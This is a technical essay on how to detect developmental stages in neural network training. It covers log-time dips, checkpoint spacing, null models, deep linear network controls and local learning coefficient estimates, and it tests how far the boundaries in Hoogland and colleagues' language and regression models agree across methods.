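| 570 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 32% | 94% |
| 2,450 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0% | 37% |

The dip appears once the rates differ by a factor of about 7.6. At that ratio, the first and second derivatives of the log-time slope are both zero at the same point. If x belongs to the slow decay and y to the fast one, the two conditions reduce to

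(1 − x)(y − 1) = 1 and x(1 − x)e^(−x) = y(y − 1)e^(−y)

The solution is x ≈ 0.80 and y ≈ 6.08, so y/x is about 7.6. If the rates are closer together than this, the humps merge into one.

Step 2,450 is a useful place to divide the run, because by then the fast decay is practically complete, while more than three quarters of the slow one is still to come. Someone studying the two processes separately would do well to take a checkpoint from each side. But nothing starts or stops at step 2,450, and the slow decay had been under way since step 0, when it was fastest. The dip therefore supports using stages to summarize this run, but it isn't evidence that the training process changed there.

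If the slow process had started only after the fast one finished, the slope would have dipped and recovered in ordinary time too. A dip in both ordinary and log time is therefore better evidence of a new process than a dip in log time alone.

The smooth power-law curve introduced at the start gets steadily flatter in both linear and log time, so log time doesn't create dips in every smooth curve. A dip in log time shows that the curve is more complicated than a power law, but not that anything happened at the dip.

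### What could justify log time?

Hoogland and colleagues use log time because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training progresses. Log time makes early and late changes visible on the same graph, which is a good reason to plot the curve that way but a weaker reason to define boundaries that way. Taken to its limit, the argument would favour a time axis that makes the whole curve equally steep. If the curve always rises, measuring time by the curve's height would do this. The slope would then be 1 everywhere, so there would be no plateaus.

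A better argument for log time is that training steps may be a poor measure of progress. The regression model's learning rate rose during the first half of training and fell during the second, so a step at the beginning changed the parameters less than a step in the middle, other things being equal. If progress is proportional to some power of the step number, replacing log steps with log progress only rescales and shifts the time axis, so the dips stay at the same steps. A researcher who uses log time therefore doesn't need to know the power, although the tolerance has to change with the scale.

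This protection fails once the learning rate starts to drop, because progress then no longer follows a single power of the step number. It also depends on where the step count begins. If the researcher restarts the count at step 2,450 in the two-decay example, perhaps because training resumed from a checkpoint there, only one hump remains, and the rest of the run has no dip.

Biologists face a similar problem. Hoogland and colleagues note that some models of cell development replace hours or days with an inferred "developmental time". For neural networks, one candidate is the total distance the parameters have moved. Any such measure of time would be more convincing if researchers chose it before looking at the boundaries, because otherwise they could keep trying measures until a dip appeared in the right place.

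### Gaps between checkpoints

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues used PCA to follow the training of language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and their plots show a sharp corner. Hoogland and colleagues found what they take to be the same feature, but as a smooth bend, and they attribute the sharp corner to the small number of checkpoints in the earlier study.

Wide checkpoint spacing can make a gradual turn look like a corner. If a path turns gradually through a right angle over 2,000 steps, checkpoints every 1,000 steps show turns of about 45 degrees, while checkpoints every 100 steps show turns of about 4.5 degrees. But smoothing also rounds off corners, and Hoogland and colleagues smoothed their path and trained a different model. A fairer comparison would be to keep only a few of their checkpoints, leave out the smoothing and see whether the corner comes back.

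They also warn about checkpoints spaced evenly in log time. This spacing saves storage but leaves wide gaps late in training, so a plot may show sharp points that more checkpoints would remove.

Checkpoint spacing can also move PCA turning points in a run with no stages. In a random walk of 50,000 equal steps, the second principal component turns at step 25,000 if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. If there are many checkpoints spaced evenly in log time from step 1, a calculation like the one for uneven walks puts the turning point at about step 11,000. It moves earlier because log spacing gives more weight to the beginning of the walk.

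Change-point detection is also sensitive to checkpoint spacing. With 991 checkpoints spaced evenly between steps 1,000 and 100,000, the earlier calculation for the smooth loss curve gave about 19 flat segments, half of which ended by step 15,400. Spacing the same number of checkpoints evenly in log time gives about 25 segments, half of which end by step 6,500. So a researcher could move the apparent end of "early training" by thousands of steps just by saving different checkpoints.

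In plateau detection, wide gaps between checkpoints mostly remove boundaries. At the average rates used above, checkpoints every 1,000 steps would reduce the LLC's measured fall in LM3 from 1.57 to about 0.8 and place its boundaries at steps 7,000 and 8,000. With checkpoints only at powers of two, the LLC would rise from step 4,096 to 8,192 and again to 16,384, so the fall would disappear.

Denser checkpoints make an unsmoothed curve more jagged, because the real change between neighbouring checkpoints shrinks as they get closer together but the noise in each measurement doesn't. Researchers who add checkpoints therefore usually need to smooth over more of them.

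### Keeping the features that persist

A researcher can try many smoothing widths instead of choosing one, and see which features remain. Computer-vision researchers developed this approach, called scale-space analysis, to follow features of a signal from fine detail to broad outline. Chaudhuri and Marron (1999) adapted it in *SiZer for exploration of structures in curves* to ask which features of a smoothed curve are "really there".

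SiZer tests whether the slope differs significantly from zero at each time and smoothing width, and shows the results on a coloured map. A significant rise followed by a significant fall at the same width marks a peak. Grey areas mark places with too few data for a meaningful test, according to the software guide on RDocumentation. These would be useful for the language model's early boundaries because, with checkpoints 100 steps apart, a smoothing width of 0.1 in log time covers only one interval between checkpoints at step 1,000, compared with 40 at step 40,000.

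SiZer is better at detecting reversals than near-plateaus. If the slope is not significantly different from zero between two rises, the curve may have flattened there, or the data may be too noisy to show that it was still rising. Testing the curvature helps, because a curve has to bend downwards and then upwards for its slope to dip. But the curvature depends on the time axis, so researchers should test it on both time axes.

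Persistence alone is weak evidence, because some false turning points persist too. On a flat curve with independent noise, doubling the smoothing width halves the number of false turning points and adds no new ones, so about two of eight will remain after two doublings. The researcher therefore has to compare the turning points that persist in the real curve with those that persist in simulated noise. SiZer's significance tests help with this, but they can mislead if they assume independent noise when the noise is correlated between checkpoints.

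Persistence also favours long features over short ones. The dip in the two-decay example survives a smoothing width of 0.5 in log time, although no event occurs there. A width of 0.14 would erase the fall in LM3, even though that fall is probably more than random noise. The waves of a random walk survive even wider smoothing. A researcher who kept only the most persistent boundaries could therefore discard a brief, real event and keep a division that reflects only the choice of time axis or the length of the run.

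## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

Researchers can test a segmentation method on runs without stages to see how often it reports false boundaries, and on runs with known stages to see how often it misses real ones. The results so far are mixed. In a small network with known local learning coefficients (LLCs), the estimates came within 1.4 of the true values but differed by 0.9 between two solutions with the same true value. Change-point detectors caught at most 9 of 26 known declines in time and also raised false alarms, largely because the measurements they monitored hardly changed in response to the declines.

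### Counting false boundaries

The false boundary rate is the average number of boundaries a method returns for a run without stages. To measure it, a researcher simulates runs as described earlier, by adding noise of matching size and correlation to a smooth trend fitted to the real measurements. Each simulated run has the same checkpoints as the real one. The researcher applies the whole segmentation procedure to each simulated run, keeping the smoothing width, the time axis and the penalty or tolerance fixed.

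The number of simulated runs limits the precision. If 5% of 1,000 simulated runs contain a boundary, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. If none of 20 runs contains one, the true percentage could still be as high as 14%.

The simulation has to include the search for a boundary as well as the final test. If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time at one fixed step, a search that can choose among 20 independent steps will find at least one false alarm in 64% of runs. *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics* (2025), which looks for changes in baseball players' performance, uses the odd-numbered observations to find a candidate and the even-numbered ones to test it. It measures false alarms by running the full procedure on 1,000 simulated series without a change. Splitting the data this way would work less well for a training run, because lingering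 noise affects odd and even checkpoints alike. Testing the candidate on a second run would be better.

The simulation also has to include any step that turns raw results into the measured series. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT to an index calculated at each of Pythia's checkpoints. It finds a boundary at step 256 in the model with 410 million parameters, where the average index rises from about 40 to 66, but none in the model with 1.4 billion. The index comes from fitting S-shaped curves to noisy results, and the paper identifies this fitting as the likely cause of a peak near 300 at step 1,000, which also raises the average after the boundary. To reproduce such peaks, the researcher would have to add noise to the underlying results and fit the curves again before running PELT, because adding noise to the finished index would not produce them.

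Simulation can also set the detection threshold. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, used it this way to monitor smartphone data from young people with unstable moods. Their method kept false alarms at the chosen level, while common alternatives were either too strict or allowed too many.

A threshold tends to look good on the data used to set it, so *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) sets its threshold on 88 stretches of data and counts false alarms on 42 others. A high percentile of the null values is also a safer basis for the threshold than their maximum, which a single odd value can determine. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the two for a measure of attention in language models. The 99th percentile varied by only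 a factor of 1.4 over about 140,000 training steps, whereas the maximum was unstable.

### The null model decides the verdict

The same run can pass or fail depending on which null model the researcher chooses. The table shows this for two of the invented loss curves, the smooth power law and the one with an extra drop of 0.3 near step 10,500. Both are measured every 100 steps with noise of 0.02. The researcher compares the fall in loss around each boundary with the fall at the same step in the simulated runs, and reports stages if the observed fall is clearly larger.

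| Null model | Verdict on the smooth curve | Verdict on the single-drop curve |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line with independent noise | Stages (wrong) | Stages (right) |
| Power law with matching noise | No stages (right) | Stages (right) |
| Trend that follows every bend | No stages (right) | No stages (wrong) |

Unlike the flat line, which is too easy to reject, the very flexible trend is too hard to reject. When made by Gaussian smoothing with a width of 100 steps, it follows the extra drop to within about 0.024, which is close to the size of the noise. Every run simulated from it then contains the drop too, so the real run looks ordinary.

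A smoothing width of 5,000 steps would keep the drop out of the trend, but it would also flatten the steep beginning of the curve, making the ordinary early decline look like a stage. Heavy smoothing can also distort the noise estimate. If the whole drop stayed in the residuals (the differences between the measurements and the trend), neighbouring residuals would have a correlation of about 0.95 even though the noise was independent. Runs simulated with such strongly correlated noise would wander widely and produce many boundaries of their own.

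Counting boundaries can also miss a real change. With flat segments, the smooth curve alone has about 18 boundaries, and the extra drop would add only about two. The size of the fall at step 10,500 is much clearer evidence, because it is about 0.3 in the real run and about 0.01 in the simulated ones.

Some researchers build a null by shuffling the real measurements, so they don't have to choose a trend. But shuffling destroys any trend, so the real series can stand out just for having one. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem in tests of whether one learning agent influences another. Training leaves a trend in every agent's behaviour, so comparing the series with shuffled copies gives too many false positives. In one of the paper's settings, accounting for training time in the null brought the false positive rate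 back to the intended level without changing the data.

Plateau detection and PCA need other nulls. To test whether the LLC really falls during LM3, a researcher could fit the best curve that can slow or flatten but never falls, then add noise estimated by rerunning the sampler with new seeds. For PCA, a suitable null is a random walk whose step lengths match the real distances between consecutive checkpoints. This preserves the uneven pace of training, which can move turning points on its own.

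These are all definitions of "no stages", and rejecting one doesn't reject the others. For example, the sum of a fast and a slow decay clearly differs from a power law, yet neither decay starts or stops during the run. Researchers who report boundaries should therefore say which null they rejected.

### Stages that researchers can switch on and off

Deep linear networks are among the best-understood systems with real stages. They have several layers with no nonlinear operations between them, so the whole network multiplies the input by a few matrices. It can only learn linear relationships, but its weights change nonlinearly during training because the layers' matrices are multiplied together. In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli used these networks as the basis for a theory of how learners come to distinguish categories.

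The smallest case has two weights per feature. If both start at α, their product a starts at α², and training moves it towards the feature's true strength s. With squared error and very small training steps,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The product grows exponentially at first, but from such a small value that the loss barely changes. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. Strong features grow faster, so the network learns them first.

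The table gives the timing for two features with strengths of 2 and 1. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The pause starts when the network has learned 90% of the strong feature and ends when it has learned 10% of the weak one.

| Initial weight α | Strong feature half learned | Weak feature half learned | Pause between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | None |
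| 0.01 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.00000001 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 7.4 |

The strong feature takes 1.1 units of time to go from 10% to 90%, and the weak one takes 2.2, almost regardless of α. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the pauses without slowing the changes. When α is 0.1, the changes overlap and the loss curve has no plateau between them in ordinary time. When α is 0.01, the slope of the loss between the changes falls to less than half of its next peak. Researchers can measure how much separation a method needs by gradually lowering α and recording the value at which the method first reports the boundary.

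The α = 0.1 case is less suitable as a control without stages because the network still learns one feature mostly before the other, so a method that found a boundary there would not be clearly wrong.

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues proved a similar result for simplified transformers in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023). A weight that starts near α and grows exponentially at rate g takes about log(1/α)/g to reach a noticeable size. The loss stays nearly flat until then, and then drops over a time that doesn't depend on α. At most one new pair of weights becomes active in each stage.

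They tested this by training a single attention head, the part of a transformer that decides which tokens to combine, to imitate another, with values of α from 0.1 down to 10⁻³². Stages were already visible at α = 0.01, and the loss curves approached a staircase as α shrank. According to the theory, reducing α from 0.01 to 10⁻³² makes the plateaus about 16 times as long while the drops stay the same length.

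Boix-Adserà and colleagues also checked the plateaus without relying on the shape of the loss curve. At five random times in the run with the smallest α, they disturbed the active weights and continued training. The weights soon returned to their earlier values, as expected if the network had been near a stable solution. In another test, they disturbed the weights just as a new weight was becoming active, and the network still reached the same next solution.

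These controls are much simpler than real training. The proof requires diagonal attention matrices, very small initial weights and infinitely small training steps. It also excludes losses like the one language models normally use, because with such losses the weights may keep growing instead of settling.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in ordinary image and language transformers. They subtracted the initial attention matrices from the trained ones and measured the "stable rank" of the difference, a smooth count of its independent directions. The stable rank rose gradually during training and stayed low. This fits the idea that networks learn one direction after another, a pattern that was clearer in an image transformer when the initial weights were smaller. But the gradual rise gives no exact times for checking the boundaries that a segmentation method finds.

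*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that a linear network's starting weights determine whether its loss plateaus during training. If the network starts near a saddle (a point where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some directions) and far from any best solution, it moves from one saddle to the next, and the loss plateaus at each. If it starts close to a best solution and far from any saddle, these plateaus don't occur. The same architecture and data can therefore supply both a control with stages and a control without them.

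Real training also has noise from random batches. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this noise does not fundamentally change the saddle-to-saddle pattern. The noise along each feature's direction is greatest before the network has completely learned that feature, which gives researchers another way to time the stages, separate from the loss.

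### Known values for the learning coefficient

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network whose intermediate solutions they could describe exactly. (This is not the Chen group that studied BERT.) The network compresses six input numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input the network represents has an arrow in a plane. In several of the solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon, and any remaining inputs have no arrow.

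The network has 18 parameters. When all six arrows form a hexagon, rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but any other small change raises the loss. Each of the 17 remaining directions adds 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of 8.5. In the pentagon, the network ignores one input, and the three parameters for that input can vary without affecting the loss, so the LLC is 7. In a variant of the pentagon, the network outputs a constant for the ignored input, which fixes those three parameters and raises the LLC to 8.5.

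| Solution | Loss | True LLC | Average estimate | Standard deviation between chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Pentagon with a constant | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

The estimates correctly place the pentagon lowest, but all three are too high. With up to ten sampling chains per estimate, the errors are roughly two to three and a half times the standard errors, which suggests bias rather than chance alone. One possible cause is that Chen and colleagues raised the average loss by discarding any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point.

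The estimates for the two solutions with a true LLC of 8.5 differ by 0.9. If training moved from one to the other, the estimated LLC could fall by 0.9 while the true LLC stayed the same. A good estimator can therefore produce a false change more than half as large as the estimated fall of 1.57 in LM3, although the networks and sampler settings differ too much to infer the size of the error in LM3.

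Moving from the pentagon with a constant to the hexagon would lower the loss by about a fifth and change what the network represents, but the true LLC is 8.5 for these same two solutions. Plateau detection would probably miss this transition even with perfect measurements, unless the LLC changed temporarily along the way.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the estimated LLC during training. The loss plateaued at values that matched their catalogue of solutions, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. The team often started training near a square arrangement of arrows so that the network would pass through several solutions. The runs are therefore useful as controls but provide little evidence of how common such stages are.

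Some estimates from these runs were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. At solutions with a high loss, the sampler moved to a better solution and returned losses lower than at its starting point. Chen and colleagues could prevent this at known solutions by tuning the sampler, using step sizes that differed by a factor of 100, but they couldn't do so during training because they didn't know in advance which solution a run would visit. The estimates were still in the correct order, so rises and falls between well-separated solutions would keep their direction. In a larger network, a sampler could move part of the way to a better solution and return an estimate that was too low but still positive, which would be much harder to notice.

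The toy model also tests the Bayesian argument for plateaus. The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and in sampling the switch occurred between 600 and 700. But Chen and colleagues never observed this switch during training. A correct prediction about the posterior is therefore not a reliable guide to what happens in training, so tests should use the solutions that the run actually visits as the known answer.

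Estimates also match the known LLCs of much larger deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates stayed accurate in these networks even at solutions found by training instead of exact ones. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked how random batches affect estimates in a small nonlinear network. The estimates nearly matched those from a slower sampler that uses all the data, so batch noise was not a major source of error in that network.

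Most of these comparisons concern finished networks, whereas plateau detection depends on estimates from the middle of training. In the toy model, the estimate rose with each drop in the loss, which suggests that the estimator can detect a real stage. This result does not show how often the complete procedure would find a boundary in a run without stages.

### Change-point alarms during a known decline

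In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) tested change-point detection on training runs with and without a known change. The networks were encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. They learned from unlabeled pairs of images that shared the same underlying factors. A simulator produced the images, so Kakati knew the three factors behind each one and could measure how accurately a linear formula recovered them from the features.

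In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. Kakati dated the onset of a decline to the first checkpoint at which accuracy had lost a fifth of its total drop. The question was whether detectors that saw only the loss and other label-free measurements would raise an alarm within ten epochs of that onset. (An epoch here is 500 training steps.)

The three detectors are designed to monitor a run as it happens. CUSUM adds up unusual changes, subtracts a small allowance at each checkpoint, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. EWMA keeps a moving average that gives 20% of the weight to the newest value. Page–Hinkley compares a running total with its earlier highest and lowest points. Kakati set each detector's threshold at 1.1 times the highest value it reached on four control runs without a decline.

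Kakati then scored the alarms on 28 runs that declined and 13 that did not. Two of the declines came too late for a fair test of timing, which left 26. The table shows the best results for several measurements.

| Measurement | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Runs with alarms among 13 without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, a part of the loss that keeps the outputs evenly spread | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, how fast variation shrinks across feature directions | 9 | 5 |
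| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| LiDAR with specially built groups of images | 23 to 25 | At most 1 |

Even nine may overstate how well the detectors work. Leaving out the special version of LiDAR, Kakati tried about 160 combinations of measurement, detector and calibration, and nine was the best result. A detector that raised one alarm per run at a random checkpoint would be timely in about 11% of the longer runs and 23% of the shorter ones, or three to six of the 26 declines. Choosing the best of many combinations could easily add a few more. With the training loss as the measurement, the best result was four.

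The false alarms partly reflect the small number of control runs. If a new run without a decline behaves just like the four controls, it has a one in five chance of reaching a higher value than any of them. The extra 10% on the threshold lowers this chance somewhat. The calibration should therefore give up to two or three false alarms in 13 runs, which matches the result for SIGReg. The other two measurements gave five to seven, which suggests a further problem. The control runs used images with a different distribution of shapes, so their ordinary trends may have differed from those in the runs Kakati tested. Under this rule, reducing the chance of a false alarm to one in 20 would take 19 well-matched controls.

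One of Kakati's two calibrations compared each run with its own measurements from epochs 30 to 60. Seven of the 26 declines began in that period, so the detector could treat part of these declines as normal. The other calibration subtracted the typical change in the control runs at the same epoch. For one measurement, this greatly reduced false alarms while catching about as many declines. It works like a null model whose trend comes from real runs rather than a chosen formula.

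Most of the missed declines, however, seem to come from the measurements rather than the detectors. The loss kept falling while the encoder lost information, and most of the 11 measurements that Kakati followed kept improving, so a detector applied to any of these had no decline to find.

The last row of the table supports this. LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread across the features. In one variation, Kakati accidentally gave the images within each group the same energy but different shapes. CUSUM and EWMA caught nearly all the declines with these groups, but at most one with normal groups under the same calibration. The variation can't be used to monitor real data because it requires knowing the factors behind each image, but it shows that the detectors worked when the measurement reflected the change.

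This test evaluated alarms for one kind of decline in small encoders. A method such as PELT, which uses the whole run before dividing it, might do better, but it would have the same difficulty with a loss curve that barely changes during the decline.

### 120 abilities with measured timing

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) studied when new abilities emerge by training transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gives 24 abilities per model and 120 in total. An ability counted as emerged at the first step where accuracy rose above 10% and stayed there for at least five checkpoints. The earliest emerged at step 100 and the latest at step 56,000.

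The timing is known only because Billa measured it separately, and nobody built the abilities to appear at set times. A gradual improvement would also cross the 10% threshold at some point. Raising the threshold to 50% moved the emergence of hard tasks by less than 15%, so their timing doesn't depend much on the threshold. Billa estimates that the 120 cases amount to about 40 independent ones, since levels of the same task are closely related.

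Billa compared five measurements with these dates by checking whether changes in each lined up best with earlier, simultaneous or later changes in performance. The LLC, estimated only for the smallest model, changed at the same time as performance in 23 of 24 cases and afterwards in one. In the same model, RankMe, which measures how many dimensions a network's internal activations effectively use, changed before performance in 86% of cases, typically by about 700 steps. The measure of curvature changed first in only 17%.

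The LLC moves together with performance, which makes it a poor early warning. But a segmentation method needs to find when a change happens, not predict it, so this result is closer to what researchers want. It also fits how Hoogland and colleagues divide a run, because they place boundaries where the LLC pauses. An ability that appears while the LLC is changing therefore falls inside a stage rather than at its edge.

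The 23 matches are weaker evidence than they seem. In the smallest model, 12 of the 24 abilities emerged in the first 600 steps, when checkpoints were 100 steps apart. A single early change in the LLC would match all 12. Billa repeated the estimate five times at three checkpoints and it varied by less than 5%, so random sampling error was probably small. But the sampler's localisation strength, γ, was 10,000, compared with 100 for Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The estimate would have depended heavily on how steep the landscape was, unless the loss also had a much greater weight in the sampler.

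RankMe's early change was also of limited use for prediction. On hard tasks, RankMe changed before the ability appeared in all cases in the two smallest models and in 75% of cases in the next two. Its early values separated hard tasks from easy ones, but this difference was already clear from the tasks. When two tasks emerged in a different order in models of different sizes, RankMe predicted the change in order only 26% of the time. In Pythia models, RankMe did not consistently change before the corresponding abilities appeared.

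All 24 abilities emerged in every model, so the study can't provide a false boundary rate, which requires runs where an ability doesn't emerge. Billa also compared whole curves instead of using a segmentation method to find boundaries, so the matches don't show that plateau detection would have placed its boundaries correctly.

### Which methods have faced both kinds of control?

Of the three methods, change-point detection has the most complete test on neural networks, because Kakati applied the same detectors and thresholds to runs with and without a known change, so the nine timely alarms can be weighed against the false ones. Plateau detection has good support from networks with known LLCs and known transitions, but the studies by Chen, Furman, Billa and their colleagues do not measure how often the full procedure returns a plateau in a run without stages.

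PCA produces turning points in random walks, which have no stages, and its path can also bend at a real transition, as it does in the modular-addition network. These results come from separate experiments that applied PCA to different quantities and judged the plots by eye, so they don't give a false boundary rate and a miss rate for a single procedure.

Deep linear networks could test all three methods under the same conditions. Runs with very small initial weights would have known stages, and runs that start near a best solution would serve as controls with no stages. With suitably large initial weights and squared error, the loss is approximately a sum of exponential decays that all begin at step 0. If two of the decay rates were far enough apart, the loss would drop a second time when plotted against log time, even though no new process had started. Runs of this kind would also show whether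 a method mistakes that drop for a stage.

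## Does agreement between methods show that a boundary is real?

Agreement between methods is good evidence for a boundary only if they would rarely agree on a false one. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, PCA and the local learning coefficient (LLC) agree more closely than they usually would by chance. In their regression model, the match is loose enough that chance could explain most of it. The best-supported boundary is the one at step 900 in the language model. Its support comes from changes in what the network had learned, and there is no PCA feature near it.

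### Why agreement can persuade

Suppose two methods each mark a boundary at 80% of real changes and at 10% of the places where nothing changed. Each method is then eight times as likely to mark a boundary at a real change as elsewhere. If their errors are unrelated, the two are 64 times as likely to both mark a boundary at a real change as elsewhere.

Now suppose that half of the first method's false boundaries have a cause that produces the same false boundaries in the second. The second method then repeats the first's errors 55% of the time instead of 10%, and the figure of 64 falls to about 12. The second method adds very little evidence, although the agreement looks the same on a plot.

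*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses agreement of this kind as converging evidence for a genuine transition. Across five seeds, several measurements changed together at about steps 230 to 250. But all of them describe text that the model generated, and two of them, dispersion and KL divergence, measure how far the counts of correct words depart from a simple random pattern. When word fragments start to join into whole words, average word length rises, and the counts of correct words and the set of misspellings change too. The agreement is good evidence that the text changed at that time, but it is worth much less than four independent confirmations.

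### How closely do the timings match?

In the first version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues found boundaries with the LLC and then used forms to support them. Forms are the times when all three PCA plots have a vertex or cusp with a shared centre. The table pairs each boundary with the form they matched to it. The range of influence is the period when the network's outputs stay at a nearly constant distance from the form.

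| Model | LLC boundary | Form | Difference | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | None | – | – |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | 8% later | 6,500–10,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | None | – | – |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | 4% later | 17,500–25,000 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 150% later | 1,800–2,600 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 14% earlier | 30,000–40,000 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 16% earlier | 90,000–125,000 |
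| Regression | None | 168,900 | – | 150,000–190,000 |
| Regression | 320,000 | None | – | – |

Forms placed at random in the run could also match a boundary by landing in the window around it. The last two columns of the next table give the chance of at least as many matches as the study found, assuming that each form falls independently and is equally likely to land anywhere. Log time starts at step 100.

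| Test | Matches | Share of run in windows (ordinary / log time) | Chance in ordinary time | Chance in log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, within 8% | 2 of 2 | 11% / 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Same, first 20,000 steps only | 2 of 2 | 26% / 12% | 7% | 1% |
| Regression model, within 8% | 0 of 4 | 16% / 8% | – | – |
| Regression model, within 16% | 2 of 4 | 31% / 15% | 37% | 11% |
| Regression model, within a factor of 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 97% / 62% | 89% | 15% |

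The language model's two matches are unlikely to be due to chance if forms could have appeared anywhere in the run. But Hoogland and colleagues did not analyse forms in LM5, which covers the last two thirds of the run, so the second row is a fairer comparison in ordinary time. The 8% window also favours the method, because it is the narrowest round figure that includes the form at step 7,000.

In the regression model, no form comes within 8% of a boundary. A percentage window wide enough to match the form at step 2,500 with the boundary at step 1,000 would cover nearly all the steps in the run, so almost any set of forms would match. The result depends on how closeness is measured. If it is measured in steps, two of the forms lie within 5,500 steps of a boundary, and forms placed at random across the steps would do that well only about 3% of the time. But one of those two is the form at step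 2,500, which counts as close only because all early points in a run are close together in steps.

Random placement is also too weak a baseline, because the turning points of a walk without stages come at predictable times. In the walk that slows as 1/t, the third component first turns at about step 7,100 of a 50,000-step run. That is 9% later than the boundary at step 6,500, almost as close as the real form. This turning point would not qualify as a form, because the walk's second component doesn't turn there, but a smooth slowdown could still put a turning point near a boundary in every run.

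Hoogland and colleagues also searched for forms partly by eye, looking for sharp points and for places where the circles that fit the curve bunch together. They counted a form as support for a boundary if it came near the end of a stage, but they didn't say how near it had to be. The published plots colour each path by its LLC stage, so anyone looking for bunched circles in them can see where the boundaries are.

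The ranges of influence match the boundaries better than the forms do. Four of the six ranges have an edge within 3% of a boundary, which random edges would achieve less than once in 500 attempts. This would be impressive if a fixed rule had set the edges, but Hoogland and colleagues describe the range as the flat bottom of a distance graph without giving a rule for where the flat part starts and ends. The matching edge is also the start of the range in the language model but the end in the regression model. If someone marked the edges without seeing the LLC curve, the ranges could be a much better test than the timing of the forms.

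The first range covers all of LM3, so PCA shows one event where the LLC shows two boundaries. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also argue that forms support some of the extra substages they found with a looser tolerance, because the ranges fall within those substages. This is weaker support than a match with a boundary, since every moment of training falls within some substage. The later version of their study leaves out the forms and divides training using the LLC alone.

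### What could mislead both methods?

The two methods are independent in one important way. PCA uses only the network's outputs, so random error in the LLC sampler can't move PCA's turning points. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also used different sets of checkpoints, 190 for the LLC and 5,000 for PCA.

Both sets of checkpoints came from the same run, however, so anything that disturbed that run could show up in both analyses. A changing learning rate is one possible disturbance. The language model's rate stayed constant, so a schedule can't explain why the methods agreed there. The regression model's rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell. No boundary lies at the peak, but a higher rate makes training noisier, which could affect both the LLC and the outputs. The LLC fell while the rate was high and began to rise at step 320,000, when the rate had dropped to about 72%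 of its maximum. Training the same network at a constant rate would show whether the boundary at step 320,000 depends on the schedule.

Smoothing also affects both curves, and it can shift lopsided peaks in the same direction. At the widths Hoogland and colleagues probably used, this might explain a difference of a few per cent between a form and a boundary, but it would not create a match between two unrelated events.

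The hardest shared cause to rule out is the pace of training. If the network changes quickly for a while and then slows down, PCA turning points shift towards the fast period, and the LLC may flatten when that period ends. Both methods would then be detecting a real change, but it could be a change in speed with no change in what the network was learning. Researchers could check for this by measuring training by how far the outputs have moved, instead of by steps, and seeing which plateaus remain.

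### What were the networks learning?

Agreement with a different kind of measurement is more informative, because the pace of training or a smoothing kernel is less likely to explain it. Hoogland and colleagues searched each stage for changes in behaviour and internal structure. Several of these changes involve two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again.

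| Stage | Change they found | How the timing fits |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | Learned bigrams, which predict the next token from the current one alone | Closest to bigram predictions at about step 900 |
| LM2 | Began using token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens | Removing positions made no visible difference until about step 900 |
| LM3 | Previous-token heads formed | Some first-layer heads had started looking back in LM2, and the rise continued in LM4 |
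| LM4 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved later in a text | The heads had started working together near the start of LM2 |
| LM5 | None | – |
| LR1 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples in the input | Reached its closest point slightly after step 1,000 |
| LR2 | Learned to use the examples | The ability appeared in the first half of the stage |
| LR3 | Many weights in the final normalisation layer fell to zero | Similar changes in other layers had started halfway through LR2 |
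| LR4 | The collapse spread to earlier layers | Continued a change from LR3 |
| LR5 | None | – |

The boundary at step 900 has the best support. At about that step, the network's predictions came within 0.3 nats (a unit of loss) of the best possible bigram score, then moved away as the network learned to use more of the text. Its loss began to depend on each token's position at the same time. A change at this step seems well established, although the two measurements partly record the same event. A network that starts to use earlier tokens needs their positions and also stops predicting like a bigram table.

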